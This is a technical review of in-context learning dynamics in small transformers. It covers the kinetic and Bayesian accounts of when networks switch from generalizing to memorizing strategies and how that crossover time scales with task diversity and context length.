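# How the crossover time between competing neural network strategies scales with task diversity, dataset size and width

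## Competing strategies and the moment one overtakes another

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the numbers that turn its input into an output, in many small steps that each aim to reduce its error on a batch of training examples. Usually more than one strategy for solving the task would reduce that error, and some networks use one strategy early in training and another later. The crossover time is the point in training at which the network's behavior becomes closer to the later strategy than to the earlier one. Researchers have measured it mainly in small networks on artificial tasks, because they can write down exactly what each strategy would predict in those settings. They want to know what causes the switch and how the crossover time changes with the variety and amount of training data and the size of the network.

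Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network that underlies today's language models, on linear regression. It had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence held 16 pairs of an input (eight random numbers) and an output (a weighted sum of those numbers, plus noise). The eight coefficients of the sum stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, so the network had to infer them from earlier pairs in the sequence. Solving a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

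The coefficients came from a fixed pool, which in one run held 128 sets, each defining a task. Throughout training, Carroll and colleagues also tested the network on tasks from outside the pool. Its error on these new tasks fell toward the lowest that any method could reach until step 14,700 of 150,000, then rose, although nothing about the data or the training objective had changed at that step. By the end of training, the network predicted much as if every sequence had to come from one of the 128 tasks.

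Task diversity, K, is the number of distinct tasks in the training data. A memorizing strategy relies on stored training tasks or examples, while a generalizing strategy also works on ones the network never saw in training. Transience means that a strategy appears during training but is lost as training continues.

### Two ideal predictors

Each strategy has an ideal form, a predictor that starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each task that might have produced the sequence. The predictor raises the probability of the tasks that fit the examples so far, then averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by those probabilities. The memorizing predictor's prior contains only the K training tasks, all equally likely. The generalizing predictor's prior is the full distribution from which the researchers drew those K tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*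 (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes both predictors in this general form for several kinds of task.

The difference is easy to compute with urns. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the experimenter picked these proportions at random between 0 and 100%. Five draws from the 80% urn give four reds. The memorizing predictor now puts nearly all its weight on the correct urn and gives a probability of 0.79 for another red. The generalizing predictor uses only the counts and gives 0.71. Now suppose that 100 draws from a new urn, which is half red, give 55 reds. The generalizing predictor gives 0.55. The memorizing predictor gives 0.80, because its prior includes only the two training urns, and the 80% urn fits 55 reds about a million times better than the 20% urn does. Memorizing therefore works better on the training tasks, especially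 when there are few examples, but fails on new ones.

For linear regression, both predictors have closed forms. The memorizing predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), is a weighted average of the K stored sets of coefficients. The weight on task i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task i makes on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples in the sequence by least squares with a penalty of size σ² that keeps the coefficients small.

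For any finite number of training tasks K, the memorizing predictor has the lowest achievable error on those tasks. Training minimizes only this error, which doesn't by itself explain why a network would pass through the generalizing strategy first. The two predictors also become more alike as K grows, because a large enough sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from, so switching from generalizing to memorizing reduces the error by less.

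The ideal predictors describe a network's outputs but not how it computes them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the connections inside a two-layer transformer and found different circuits for generalizing and memorizing. But transience can occur without separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines, simpler learners whose internal features stay fixed, on the same regression problem. As the sample grows, these learners acquire the memorizing solution in order of polynomial degree. The terms up to degree three approximate ridge regression, and the higher-degree terms then move the predictions toward the stored tasks. On this view, a network that generalizes has learned only part of the memorizing solution.

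Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks and altered the pools' fourth-order statistics, or kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are). When the kurtosis matched a Gaussian's, the network kept generalizing to the end of training. When it differed from the Gaussian value by 0.3 times as much as in an ordinary pool, the network memorized later than it did with an ordinary pool. The number of tasks, K, was the same in every run, so K alone does not determine the crossover time.

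### The test beds

Four artificial problems supply most of the measurements against K.

| Test bed | One task | Generalizing strategy | Memorizing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A set of coefficients | Estimate the coefficients from the pairs in the sequence | Work out which stored coefficients fit |
| Urns | An urn with its own mix of ball types | Count the balls drawn so far | Work out which urn it is and recall its mix |
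| Markov chains | A table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next | Count the moves in the sequence | Work out which chain it is and recall its table |
| Item-label classification | An item with its label | Find the item among the examples and copy its label | Recall the label from the weights |

Unlike the rest, classification mixes many tasks in one sequence. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), each item is a list of 63 random numbers with one of two labels. The network sees 100 labeled items and then a query item, which always has a labeled copy among the 100. It can either copy the label from that item (in-context learning) or recall it from its weights (in-weights learning).

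For Markov chains over ten states, Gibson and colleagues needed four ideal predictors, because a network can either generalize or memorize, and can do so using the frequencies of either single states or neighboring pairs. At almost every K, their transformer first learned to generalize from single-state frequencies. The relevant crossover comes later, when the network switches from generalizing with pair frequencies to memorizing with them.

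### How the threshold and the transience came to light

This field rests on findings that two groups reported in 2023. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression tasks, with 16 examples per sequence, and varied the number of tasks, K. With up to about 64 tasks, the trained networks behaved like dMMSE. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression and did far better on new tasks than dMMSE would. The group then trained the networks on more sequences without adding tasks. This pushed the networks toward memorizing only up to a point between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), which the group called the task-diversity threshold. Beyond it, more training brought the networks closer to ridge regression, although one would expect it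 to push them toward memorizing too. In a smaller, four-layer network, the threshold lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, worked with images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 classes of character with 20 images each. A training sequence showed eight labeled images and then a query. Three of the eight came from the query's class, and each class kept the same label throughout, so copying from the context and recalling from the weights both gave the right answer. Two separate tests told the strategies apart:

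- The test for in-context learning assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random to two classes, so that recall was useless and guessing scored 50%.
- The test for in-weights learning removed the query's class from the context, so that copying was useless.

Earlier work with the same set-up stopped training after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then decayed, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because copying from the context was enough to solve the training task completely. More classes made the decay more gradual, but changing the network's depth had no consistent effect.

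Regression networks did the same. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, called this "forgetting" and found it only at intermediate task diversities, between 2^6 and 2^12 tasks. Their networks ended up matching dMMSE with up to 2^6 tasks and ridge regression with 2^12 or more.

Papers have used "task-diversity threshold" for two different boundaries in K. The generalizing strategy never gets established below the lower boundary, and it has persisted in every run so far above the upper one. A crossover from generalizing to memorizing occurs only between the two. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, at roughly 10,000 item-label pairs, is a lower boundary, while that of Raventós and colleagues is an upper one. Gibson and colleagues estimated both boundaries for a single kind of network, at about 94 and about 7,000 chains.

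The upper boundary is harder to establish because no finite run can show that a crossover will never happen. A run that ends before the crossover is censored, meaning it gives only a lower bound on the crossover time. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, to two million steps, and the threshold did not move. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing in their urn experiments, even at high K, and they dispute that networks above the threshold only move closer to the generalizing predictor.

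### Three times with similar names

The onset time is when the generalizing strategy appears. Nguyen and Reddy measured it by recording how long their network took to acquire in-context learning. Onset is often abrupt. In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the loss drops suddenly at onset, and above the lower boundary this happens at about the same step regardless of K.

The takeover time is the time from the start of training until the memorizing strategy overtakes the generalizing one. This is the crossover time in the strict sense, and Wurgaft and colleagues call it the time to transience.

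The network generalizes from the onset time until the takeover time. Gibson and colleagues report the length of this interval, which grows without limit in their data as K approaches the upper boundary.

Some papers report none of these. In Carroll and colleagues' example, error on new tasks was lowest at 14,700 steps. Raventós and colleagues likewise recorded when the network came closest to ridge regression. Such a turning point falls between the onset and the takeover, when the network has begun to move away from the generalizing predictor but is still closer to it than to the memorizing one. Turning points are easy to find, and their times may well grow with K in the same way as takeover times, but this is not guaranteed.

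### Reading the crossover off a training run

The most direct readout compares the network's predictions with those of both ideal predictors. Write d(A, B) for the average difference between the predictions of A and B, h for the network, G for the generalizing predictor and M for the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues define the relative distance as

relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

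The score is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. The crossover occurs when the score reaches 0.5, where the network is equally far from both. A network that resembles neither predictor can also score 0.5, as may happen very early in training when it outputs little more than an average, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances and apply their theory only after this early phase. When K is large, the two predictors are so similar that d(G, M) is small, and a slight imperfection in the network can shift the score considerably.

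Gibson and colleagues date the takeover to the step at which training loss falls below the generalizing predictor's average loss on sequences from the K training tasks. This threshold can be computed in advance, and a network can get below it only by exploiting knowledge of those particular tasks. The method needs no test on new tasks. But it detects when memorizing first gives a net reduction in loss, which may happen while the network has stored only some of the chains and still generalizes on the rest. The step therefore need not coincide with a relative distance of 0.5.

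In classification, researchers usually record when accuracy passes a threshold. Nguyen and Reddy dated the onset of in-context learning to the point where accuracy on new items exceeded 95%. A threshold of 80% would have given almost the same date, since accuracy jumps from chance to near perfect within a short stretch of training. The decay that Singh and colleagues observed is far more gradual, so the choice of threshold can move the measured crossover by millions of steps. Accuracy on the in-weights test does not clearly date the crossover either, because it rose only slowly in their runs. This is partly because the test sequences, which contain no example of the query's class, look unlike anything in training.

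### Power laws and exponents

Most claims about how the crossover time scales take the form of a power law, in which time is proportional to K^a and a is the scaling exponent. Suppose the crossover comes at step 1,000 when K is 100. Quadrupling K to 400 moves it to step 2,000 if a is 0.5, step 4,000 if a is 1, and step 16,000 if a is 2. On a plot of log time against log K, a power law is a straight line with slope a. Real data may curve instead, in which case the slope at each point, called the local slope, varies with K.

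The turning points of Carroll and colleagues show how this looks in practice. The slopes below follow from their published times.

| K | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Local slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | – |
| 32 | 3,180 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 1.53 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 0.68 |

The slope between the first and last points is 0.84, but no straight line fits the points well. They come from one run per value of K, and all of them fall within the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) was still rising. Raventós and colleagues studied the same regression problem with a smaller network and a different noise level and training schedule, and fitted an exponent of about 0.47 to the corresponding times for K up to 2^10. Doubling K multiplies the time by 1.4 with that exponent, compared with 1.8 with a slope of 0.84.

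An exponent also depends on which of the three times it describes. Suppose the onset comes at step 10,000 for every K, and the interval lasts 10,000 steps at K = 100 and 40,000 at K = 200. The interval then has an exponent of 2, but the takeover time rises from 20,000 to 50,000 steps, so its exponent is only about 1.3. Some published exponents don't describe a crossover. For example, Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part of a network alone and found that the time it needs to store K item-label pairs grows as K^0.7.

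### Three accounts of the switch

In Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic account, the crossover depends on how quickly the network learns each strategy, and having more tasks slows memorization but not generalization. In the Bayesian account of Wurgaft and colleagues, and a more qualitative version by Carroll and colleagues, the crossover comes when the memorizing strategy's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. In the capacity account, a limit on what the network can store determines whether, and how late, memorization overtakes generalization. Different accounts can be true of different boundaries in the same network. For example, Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary in their Markov-chain networks to a race between circuits and the upper one to limited capacity.

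## The kinetic account: two circuits learning at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy attribute their network's switch from memorization to in-context learning on a classification task to timing, not to a lack of room to store every item-label pair. In their account, extra pairs slow only memorization, and whichever strategy is learned first removes most of the error from which the other would have learned. They rejected the storage explanation for their network because the part that memorizes showed no sign of a limit with up to 50,000 pairs, yet the whole network switched to in-context learning at roughly 10,000.

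### A network reduced to a sum

The full network has one attention head followed by a three-layer feedforward network. An attention head compares the query with every item in the context and returns a weighted average of their contents, with the most weight on the best matches. A feedforward network processes each position without access to the rest of the sequence. To make the mathematics tractable, Nguyen and Reddy replaced this network with a minimal model in which the two parts work separately. The feedforward network receives only the query item, so it can only recall a label, while the head can only copy one from the context. Each part outputs a score, positive for one label and negative for the other, and the model adds the two scores to get its answer.

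Two numbers describe everything the head can learn:

- β sets how strongly the head prefers an item identical to the query. The matching item gets a share e^β/(e^β + L − 1) of the attention, where L is the context length, here the number of labeled items. With 100 items, the share is 1% at β = 0 and 60% at β = 5.
- w sets how much the label that the head retrieves counts in the sum.

Copying needs both numbers to be large, and training starts with both near zero, where the loss is almost flat. At β = 0 the head simply averages all 100 labels. The average is a weak clue, because the query is one of the 100 items: if 55 of them have the positive label, the query's label is positive with probability 0.55. This clue slowly raises w. Once w is positive, extra attention to the matching item lowers the loss, so β rises too, which in turn makes a larger w more useful. Near the start, leaving out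 a small term that restrains w, training follows

dw/dt ≈ (c/L) · e^β and dβ/dt ≈ (c/L) · w · e^β.

Here c is the average probability that the feedforward network gives to the wrong label. It is ½ before the network has learned anything and 0 once it has memorized everything. The factor 1/L makes the start slow, and the exponential makes the end fast, so accuracy on new items stays at chance for a long time and then jumps.

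Nguyen and Reddy tested this explanation by training the full network on contexts with exactly 50 labels of each kind, which removes the clue. They did about 20 runs for each number of pairs K. In the minimal model without the clue, w and β can either rise or fall together, and if they fall, the model may never learn to copy. In the experiment, far fewer runs acquired in-context learning, and the threshold value of K rose greatly.

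### How each circuit slows the other

In the minimal model, the two parts share no weights, but the same error drives learning in both. The factor c appears in both equations, so the head learns more slowly as the feedforward network memorizes. If memorization finishes first, c reaches zero and the head stops learning for good, even though copying would have worked just as well on the training data.

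The head's effect on memorization depends on the stage of training. While the head is on the flat part of the loss, its contribution is of order 1/L, and the feedforward network memorizes as if the head were not there. Once copying works, the head's score makes nearly every training answer correct. The remaining error, and with it the speed of memorization, is multiplied by e^(−w). At w = 5, memorization is about 150 times slower than it would be without in-context learning.

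### From learning speeds to exponents

Suppose first that the items are new in every sequence, so that K is infinite and memorizing is impossible. Then c stays at ½, and solving the equations from w = 0 gives the time to acquire in-context learning:

t ≈ L · √(2π) · e^(−β₀),

in units proportional to training steps, where β₀ is the starting value of β. The time is proportional to L because one matching item has to stand out among L. It also depends exponentially on β₀. A run that starts at β₀ = −0.5 takes 2.7 times as long as one that starts at +0.5, so ordinary randomness in the initial weights should produce a few very late runs.

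When K is finite, the head has only a limited amount of error to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy track the amount used by time t as I(t), twice the integral of c from the start of training to t. If c stayed at ½, I(t) would equal t. As the feedforward network memorizes, I(t) levels off at a ceiling, which one can read as the time needed to memorize the K pairs. The network acquires in-context learning only if the time in the formula above is less than this ceiling.

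If the feedforward network can never finish memorizing, the ceiling is infinite and in-context learning always emerges eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. Very uneven data have the same effect in a network with plenty of capacity, because some pairs are so rare that some error on them always remains.

Existing theory does not predict how the ceiling depends on K, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the feedforward network alone on sets of 500 to 50,000 pairs. Their exponent of 0.7 comes from these measurements. The exponent would be 1 if the network needed a fixed number of repetitions per pair. At 0.7, it needs fewer repetitions per pair as the set grows.

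The threshold is the K at which the two times are equal. The time to acquire in-context learning is proportional to L and the time to memorize is proportional to K^0.7, so the threshold is proportional to L^(1/0.7), or L^1.43. Doubling the context length doubles the time to acquire in-context learning, and in that time the network can memorize 2.7 times as many pairs.

### Tests on the full network

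To test the threshold law, Nguyen and Reddy trained the original one-layer transformer at several context lengths and many values of K, and located the threshold at each length. The thresholds grew as L^1.41, close to the predicted L^1.43. The prediction used only the minimal model and the separate memorization runs, so the agreement is good evidence that the threshold in this network comes from a race between the two circuits. The exponent 1.43 may not hold for other networks or data, because it is derived from 0.7, a value fitted to one feedforward network on one kind of data. The theory also assumes that different items are completely dissimilar, which fails once the context is long relative to the 63 numbers in each item.

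They tested the acquisition time with fresh items at every step, using about 100 sets of random starting weights for each context length. The median time grew in proportion to L, and it did so in a two-layer transformer too. The distributions had the expected long tail of late runs.

Near the threshold, the theory implies that runs should split into two groups. I(t) climbs steeply and then flattens, so a run either accumulates the error it needs during the climb or never does. About 250 runs with K = 9,666 split this way. Some acquired in-context learning early, others had not acquired it when training stopped at about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between. The average acquisition time means little at such a K because it mixes early successes with runs that may never succeed, so the fraction of runs that succeed is a better measure.

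Another test bears directly on the assumption that the two scores simply add up. While copying dominates, the loss on sequences that contain the answer should be about e^(−w). If the context has no copy of the query, the head picks up the label of some other item, which is wrong half the time at a cost of about w, so the average loss should be about w/2. Eliminating w leaves

loss without a copy ≈ −½ · log(loss with a copy).

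The runs in which in-context learning later faded followed this curve closely. The full network can mix the two computations, because its feedforward part also receives the head's output, but in this respect it behaved like their sum.

### Why in-context learning fades

The threshold law concerns only the lower boundary. For the later crossover back to memorizing, Nguyen and Reddy need one more ingredient, regularization, which is a penalty that pulls weights toward zero. Once the network copies reliably, the loss is approximately

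s · e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where λ is the strength of the penalty on w. The quantity s measures how much the feedforward network still has to memorize, falling from 1 toward 0. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. With it, w settles where the two terms balance, which is where w · e^w = s/λ. The values below follow from this formula for λ = 0.001.

| Left to memorize (s) | Attention weight (w) | Memorization slower by a factor of |
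|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 2 |

The feedforward network continues to memorize while the head is working, very slowly at first. As s falls, the head contributes less to reducing the loss, the penalty shrinks w, and memorization is held back less. In-context learning has disappeared by the time s falls to about λ. In the full one-layer network, in-context learning likewise faded only when the penalty was stronger on the attention weights than on the feedforward weights.

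None of this gives the fading time as a function of K. The paper's appendix derives the condition that s must fall to about λ, but not when it does so, and the accompanying experiment varies only the penalty. Nguyen and Reddy recorded the step at which accuracy on new items had dropped to 90% after reaching at least 99%, and found that this step came earlier with a stronger penalty. With a very weak penalty they saw no fading before training ended, and with a very strong one the network never acquired in-context learning.

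The exponent of 0.7 was measured without in-context learning, so it does not by itself show how the fading time scales with K. If the curves of s against time for different K had the same shape and were only stretched in time by K^0.7, the brake, which depends only on s and λ, would lengthen them all by the same factor, and the fading time would also grow as K^0.7. But Nguyen and Reddy do not test whether the curves behave this way, and they fitted the 0.7 to c rather than s. The two could scale differently, since s depends much more heavily on the few pairs that the network has memorized worst.

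### Moving the boundary in Markov-chain networks

The evidence so far consists of numbers that match. Gibson and colleagues instead changed the speed of each circuit and checked whether the lower boundary moved. This boundary is at about 94 chains, and below it their network goes straight from using single-state frequencies to generalize to using them to memorize.

Above the boundary, the network first forms an induction head, a two-layer attention circuit that generalizes from pairs of neighboring states. The first layer adds to each position a record of the state just before it. The second layer attends to positions whose record matches the current state and averages the states there, which are those that followed the current state earlier in the sequence. Gibson and colleagues counted the induction head as formed if the second layer put more than 45% of its attention on such positions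 at some point in the first 10,000 steps. Their 64 runs at K = 94, each with a different seed, split into two groups much as Nguyen and Reddy's had, with the head forming either early or not at all.

They then made two interventions, each with four seeds:

- To slow the generalizing circuit, they cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size. The network's outputs for given weights did not change. They also trained for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. The boundary rose about twofold.
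- To speed up memorization, they fed the identity of the chain behind each sequence into the second feedforward block. The boundary rose about tenfold.

Both shifts are in the direction a race implies, and in separate checks each intervention changed the speed of its target circuit with little effect on the other. Slowing the gradient gives cleaner evidence because it leaves the network's architecture, and hence its storage capacity, unchanged. Supplying the chain's identity saves time, but it also spares the network from inferring the chain from single-state frequencies, which works badly when there are many chains. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the ideal single-state memorizer gets worse as K grows, until the pair-frequency generalizer beats it even on the training chains. Some of the tenfold shift may therefore reflect a more accurate memorizing strategy as well as a faster one.

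Their explanation of the race also differs slightly from Nguyen and Reddy's. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions. Training shifts the weight toward the circuit that currently predicts better, and the other circuit then receives smaller updates. A small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the trailing circuit would have predicted better after full training.

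The size of the shifts is weak evidence about exponents. A tenfold cut in one gradient does not make the whole induction head form ten times more slowly, because the second layer learns matching at its own speed.

### How long the generalizing circuit takes to form

Gibson and colleagues also derived the formation time of the induction head for an unlimited supply of chains. Before the first layer learns to single out the previous state, it averages all the states so far, so the previous state makes up 1/i of the average at position i. This small share is enough for the second layer to begin matching. Adding up the shares over a sequence of length L gives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/L, which is roughly log L, and the matching strength grows at a rate proportional to (log L)/L. The formation time is therefore proportional to L/log L if the network predicts only the state after a sequence of fixed length.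 In the usual autoregressive training, the network predicts the next state at every position, and the short contexts near the beginning speed up learning. The formation time then becomes proportional to 2L/(log L)².

The autoregressive law holds under narrow conditions. In tests with three seeds per point, it matched networks that used plain stochastic gradient descent and a learned bias for each distance between positions. It failed with the common optimizer AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This division cancels the dependence on L, and the formation time became roughly constant. The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position encoding, which represents position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The network that gave the boundary of 94 chains uses both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the law does not describe it.

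*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a third derivation, with much steeper scaling. It studies a simplified two-layer transformer that labels a query item from a list of item-label pairs. Items and labels occupy separate positions, so the network has to learn both which label belongs to each item and which item matches the query. The paper proves that, if all weights start at zero, training can move them in only 19 independent directions, and finds that three of these are enough to form the induction head. When only those three are free to change, the formation time is proportional to L².

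| Derivation | Setting | Formation time grows as | Increase from L = 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Copying with one attention layer | L | 4 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, fixed length | L/log L | 3.2 times |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, autoregressive | 2L/(log L)² | 2.6 times |
| Muşat and colleagues | Item-label pairs, two layers, zero initial weights | L² | 16 times |

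These differences affect the threshold because, in a race, its exponent is the exponent of the formation time divided by that of the memorization time. If memorization time still scaled as K^0.7, a formation time proportional to L² would make the threshold grow as L^2.9 rather than L^1.43. The kinetic account thus implies a relation between the exponents, but their values depend on the architecture, the optimizer and the task.

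In natural text, the effect of context length can even reverse. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that longer contexts make induction heads appear earlier. Longer contexts make retrieval harder, as in the artificial tasks, but they also put more text into each training step and contain more of the repeated word pairs that induction heads use. These two effects seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

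### Circuits that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy's derivation assumes that the two circuits are independent except for the error they both reduce. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found circuits that also help each other. They trained two-layer transformers without feedforward blocks on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled images and then a query from the same class as one of them. In-context learning appeared and then faded, and a hybrid strategy replaced it, not pure recall. The network had stored which label goes with which class, but could produce the label only if it appeared in the context. Otherwise, accuracy was 0.08%.

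Both strategies used the same second layer. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of the network throughout training and replaced the second layer in each with the one from the end of training. Except at the very beginning, the snapshots behaved as before, including those from the period of in-context learning. The switch between strategies took place in the first layer, where the heads went from attending to the previous position to attending to their own.

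Because of this overlap, the slower strategy can help the faster one form. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made little progress. It learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, if they took it between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. The strategies still competed. When they started ordinary training from a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning never appeared.

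Some of the overlap may be due to the architecture. Without feedforward blocks, the attention layers have to both store the labels and do the copying, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's network has a separate place for memorizing. The main result was similar after feedforward blocks were added, but with fewer images per class, in-context learning disappeared and later came back.

The two studies' findings on why in-context learning fades are more compatible than their disagreement suggests. Singh and colleagues normally used different drawings of the query's character in the context. When they used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted. Nguyen and Reddy's contexts always contain an identical copy of the query item, and in-context learning persists in their model unless regularization erodes it.

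Singh and colleagues fitted no scaling exponents, but cooperation between circuits would change the exponents that Nguyen and Reddy derived. If in-context learning depends on parts that the memorizing circuit builds, a larger K slows memorization and so delays in-context learning too. Suppose the time to acquire in-context learning grows as L · K^b instead of L. Setting this equal to the memorization time, which grows as K^0.7, gives a threshold K proportional to L^(1/(0.7 − b)), so a b of just 0.2 would raise the exponent from 1.43 to 2. The measured exponent is 1.41, so any such effect in the one-layer network is at most very small. The Markov-chain network shows no sign of one either, since above the lower boundary its induction head forms at about the same step for every K.

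The objection applies more strongly to the later crossover. In the Markov-chain network, the induction head and the pair-frequency memorizing circuit that replaces it both need a first layer that attends to the previous state. A network that has already learned to generalize therefore has part of the memorizing circuit, but it has little error left from which to learn the rest. Neither is true of a feedforward network that starts from scratch and only memorizes, so there is no reason to expect its exponent of 0.7 to apply to the takeover time. A fixed power of K also could not describe the interval that Gibson and colleagues measured, because that interval grows without limit as K approaches the upper boundary.

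## The Bayesian account: better fit against greater complexity

In the kinetic account, a race between circuits decides whether a network generalizes at all, but there is no formula for how the time of the later switch to memorizing depends on K. Wurgaft and colleagues derived such a formula without reference to circuits. They used rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best way to pursue a goal within the learner's limits. Here the goal is to predict the training sequences, and the limits are that a network learns inefficiently and favors simple solutions. They argue that an explanation tied to one circuit can't be general, because they also saw transience in one-layer transformers that were trained on urns and never formed an induction head.

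### Posterior odds

Suppose a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 are fair and one lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, so the prior odds that it is the biased one are 1 to 99. Ten tosses then give eight heads, which is 6.9 times as probable with the biased coin as with a fair one. This ratio is the Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of about 1 to 14, so the coin is still more likely to be fair. If heads keep coming up 80% of the time, the Bayes factor reaches about 325 after 30 tosses, and the posterior odds favor the biased coin by 3.3 to 1.

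Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −4.6 and rise by an average of 0.19 per toss, so they reach zero after about 24 tosses. The crossover time is the initial handicap divided by the average evidence gained per toss.

In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, the two hypotheses are the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and training sequences take the place of tosses. The memorizing predictor, like the biased coin, has a low prior probability because it is complex, but it gains on the generalizing predictor with each sequence because it fits the training data better. The model is Bayesian at two levels, since each predictor also uses Bayesian inference to work out the task within a sequence.

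The model also gives the network's output at any point in training as an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by their posterior probabilities. When the log odds are zero, both weights are one half, which corresponds to a relative distance of 0.5.

### Two assumptions about learning

An ideal Bayesian learner would take the full evidence from every sequence, but a neural network does not. To allow for this, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power of training time:

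loss(t) ≈ loss(∞) + A/t^α.

In the Bayesian account, each training step counts in proportion to the excess loss that remains, A/t^α. Adding up the steps gives an effective amount of evidence equal to γ · t^(1−α), where γ is a constant. If α were 0.5 and γ were 1, a million steps would count as 1,000 and four million as 2,000.

This part of the derivation is loose. With a larger α, the loss falls faster but evidence builds up more slowly. That is reasonable if a network learns less from each step as its error shrinks, as in the kinetic account, but Wurgaft and colleagues don't derive it from the training dynamics. They also treat γ as the same for every K, although it contains the average loss of a predictor, which can depend on K.

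The other assumption is that simpler predictors have a higher prior probability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor, written C here, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A standard prior in algorithmic information theory gives the predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−C), so each extra bit halves it. Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−C^β) instead, because a program's length may not match the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer. (This β has nothing to do with the attention strength in the kinetic model.)

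The exponent β strongly affects the prior odds. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the generalizing program takes 5,000 bits and the memorizing one 50,000. With β = 1, the prior odds against memorizing are 2^45,000 to 1. With β = 0.3, the penalties shrink to 12.9 and 25.7 bits, and the odds are only about 7,000 to 1.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it with file compressors. They write each predictor as a Python program, add any data it needs, compress the result with four standard compressors and use the smallest file size as the estimate. The generalizing program for urns or regression is the same for every K, but the memorizing program includes a table of all K tasks. Randomly drawn tasks hardly compress, so the memorizing program's compressed file grows roughly in proportion to K once the table is much larger than the code.

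### The crossover formula

Let Δℓ be the loss gap, meaning how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on sequences from the training tasks. Let ΔC be the complexity gap, log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β), where M and G stand for the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The log posterior odds in favor of memorizing are then

log odds = γ · t^(1−α) · Δℓ − ΔC.

Early in training, the complexity gap outweighs the evidence, so the network generalizes. The evidence grows with t while the complexity gap stays fixed, and the two are equal at

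t* = [ΔC / (γ · Δℓ)]^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks delay the crossover in two ways. They make the memorizing predictor more complex, which raises ΔC, and they make the two predictors more alike, which lowers Δℓ.

To show how the formula gives an exponent, suppose, with invented values, that ΔC grows as K^0.7, Δℓ shrinks as K^−0.3 and α is 0.5. The ratio in the brackets then grows as K^0.7 · K^0.3, which is K. The outer power is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so t* grows as K^2. If the crossover came at step 10,000 with 100 tasks, it would come at step 40,000 with 200 tasks and step 160,000 with 400.

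In general, if ΔC grows as K^p and Δℓ shrinks as K^−q, t* scales as K^((p + q)/(1 − α)). It grows faster than linearly in K only if p + q is greater than 1 − α, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee.

| p | q | α | Scaling exponent of t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The exponent is very sensitive to α. When p + q = 1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the exponent from 2 to 2.5.

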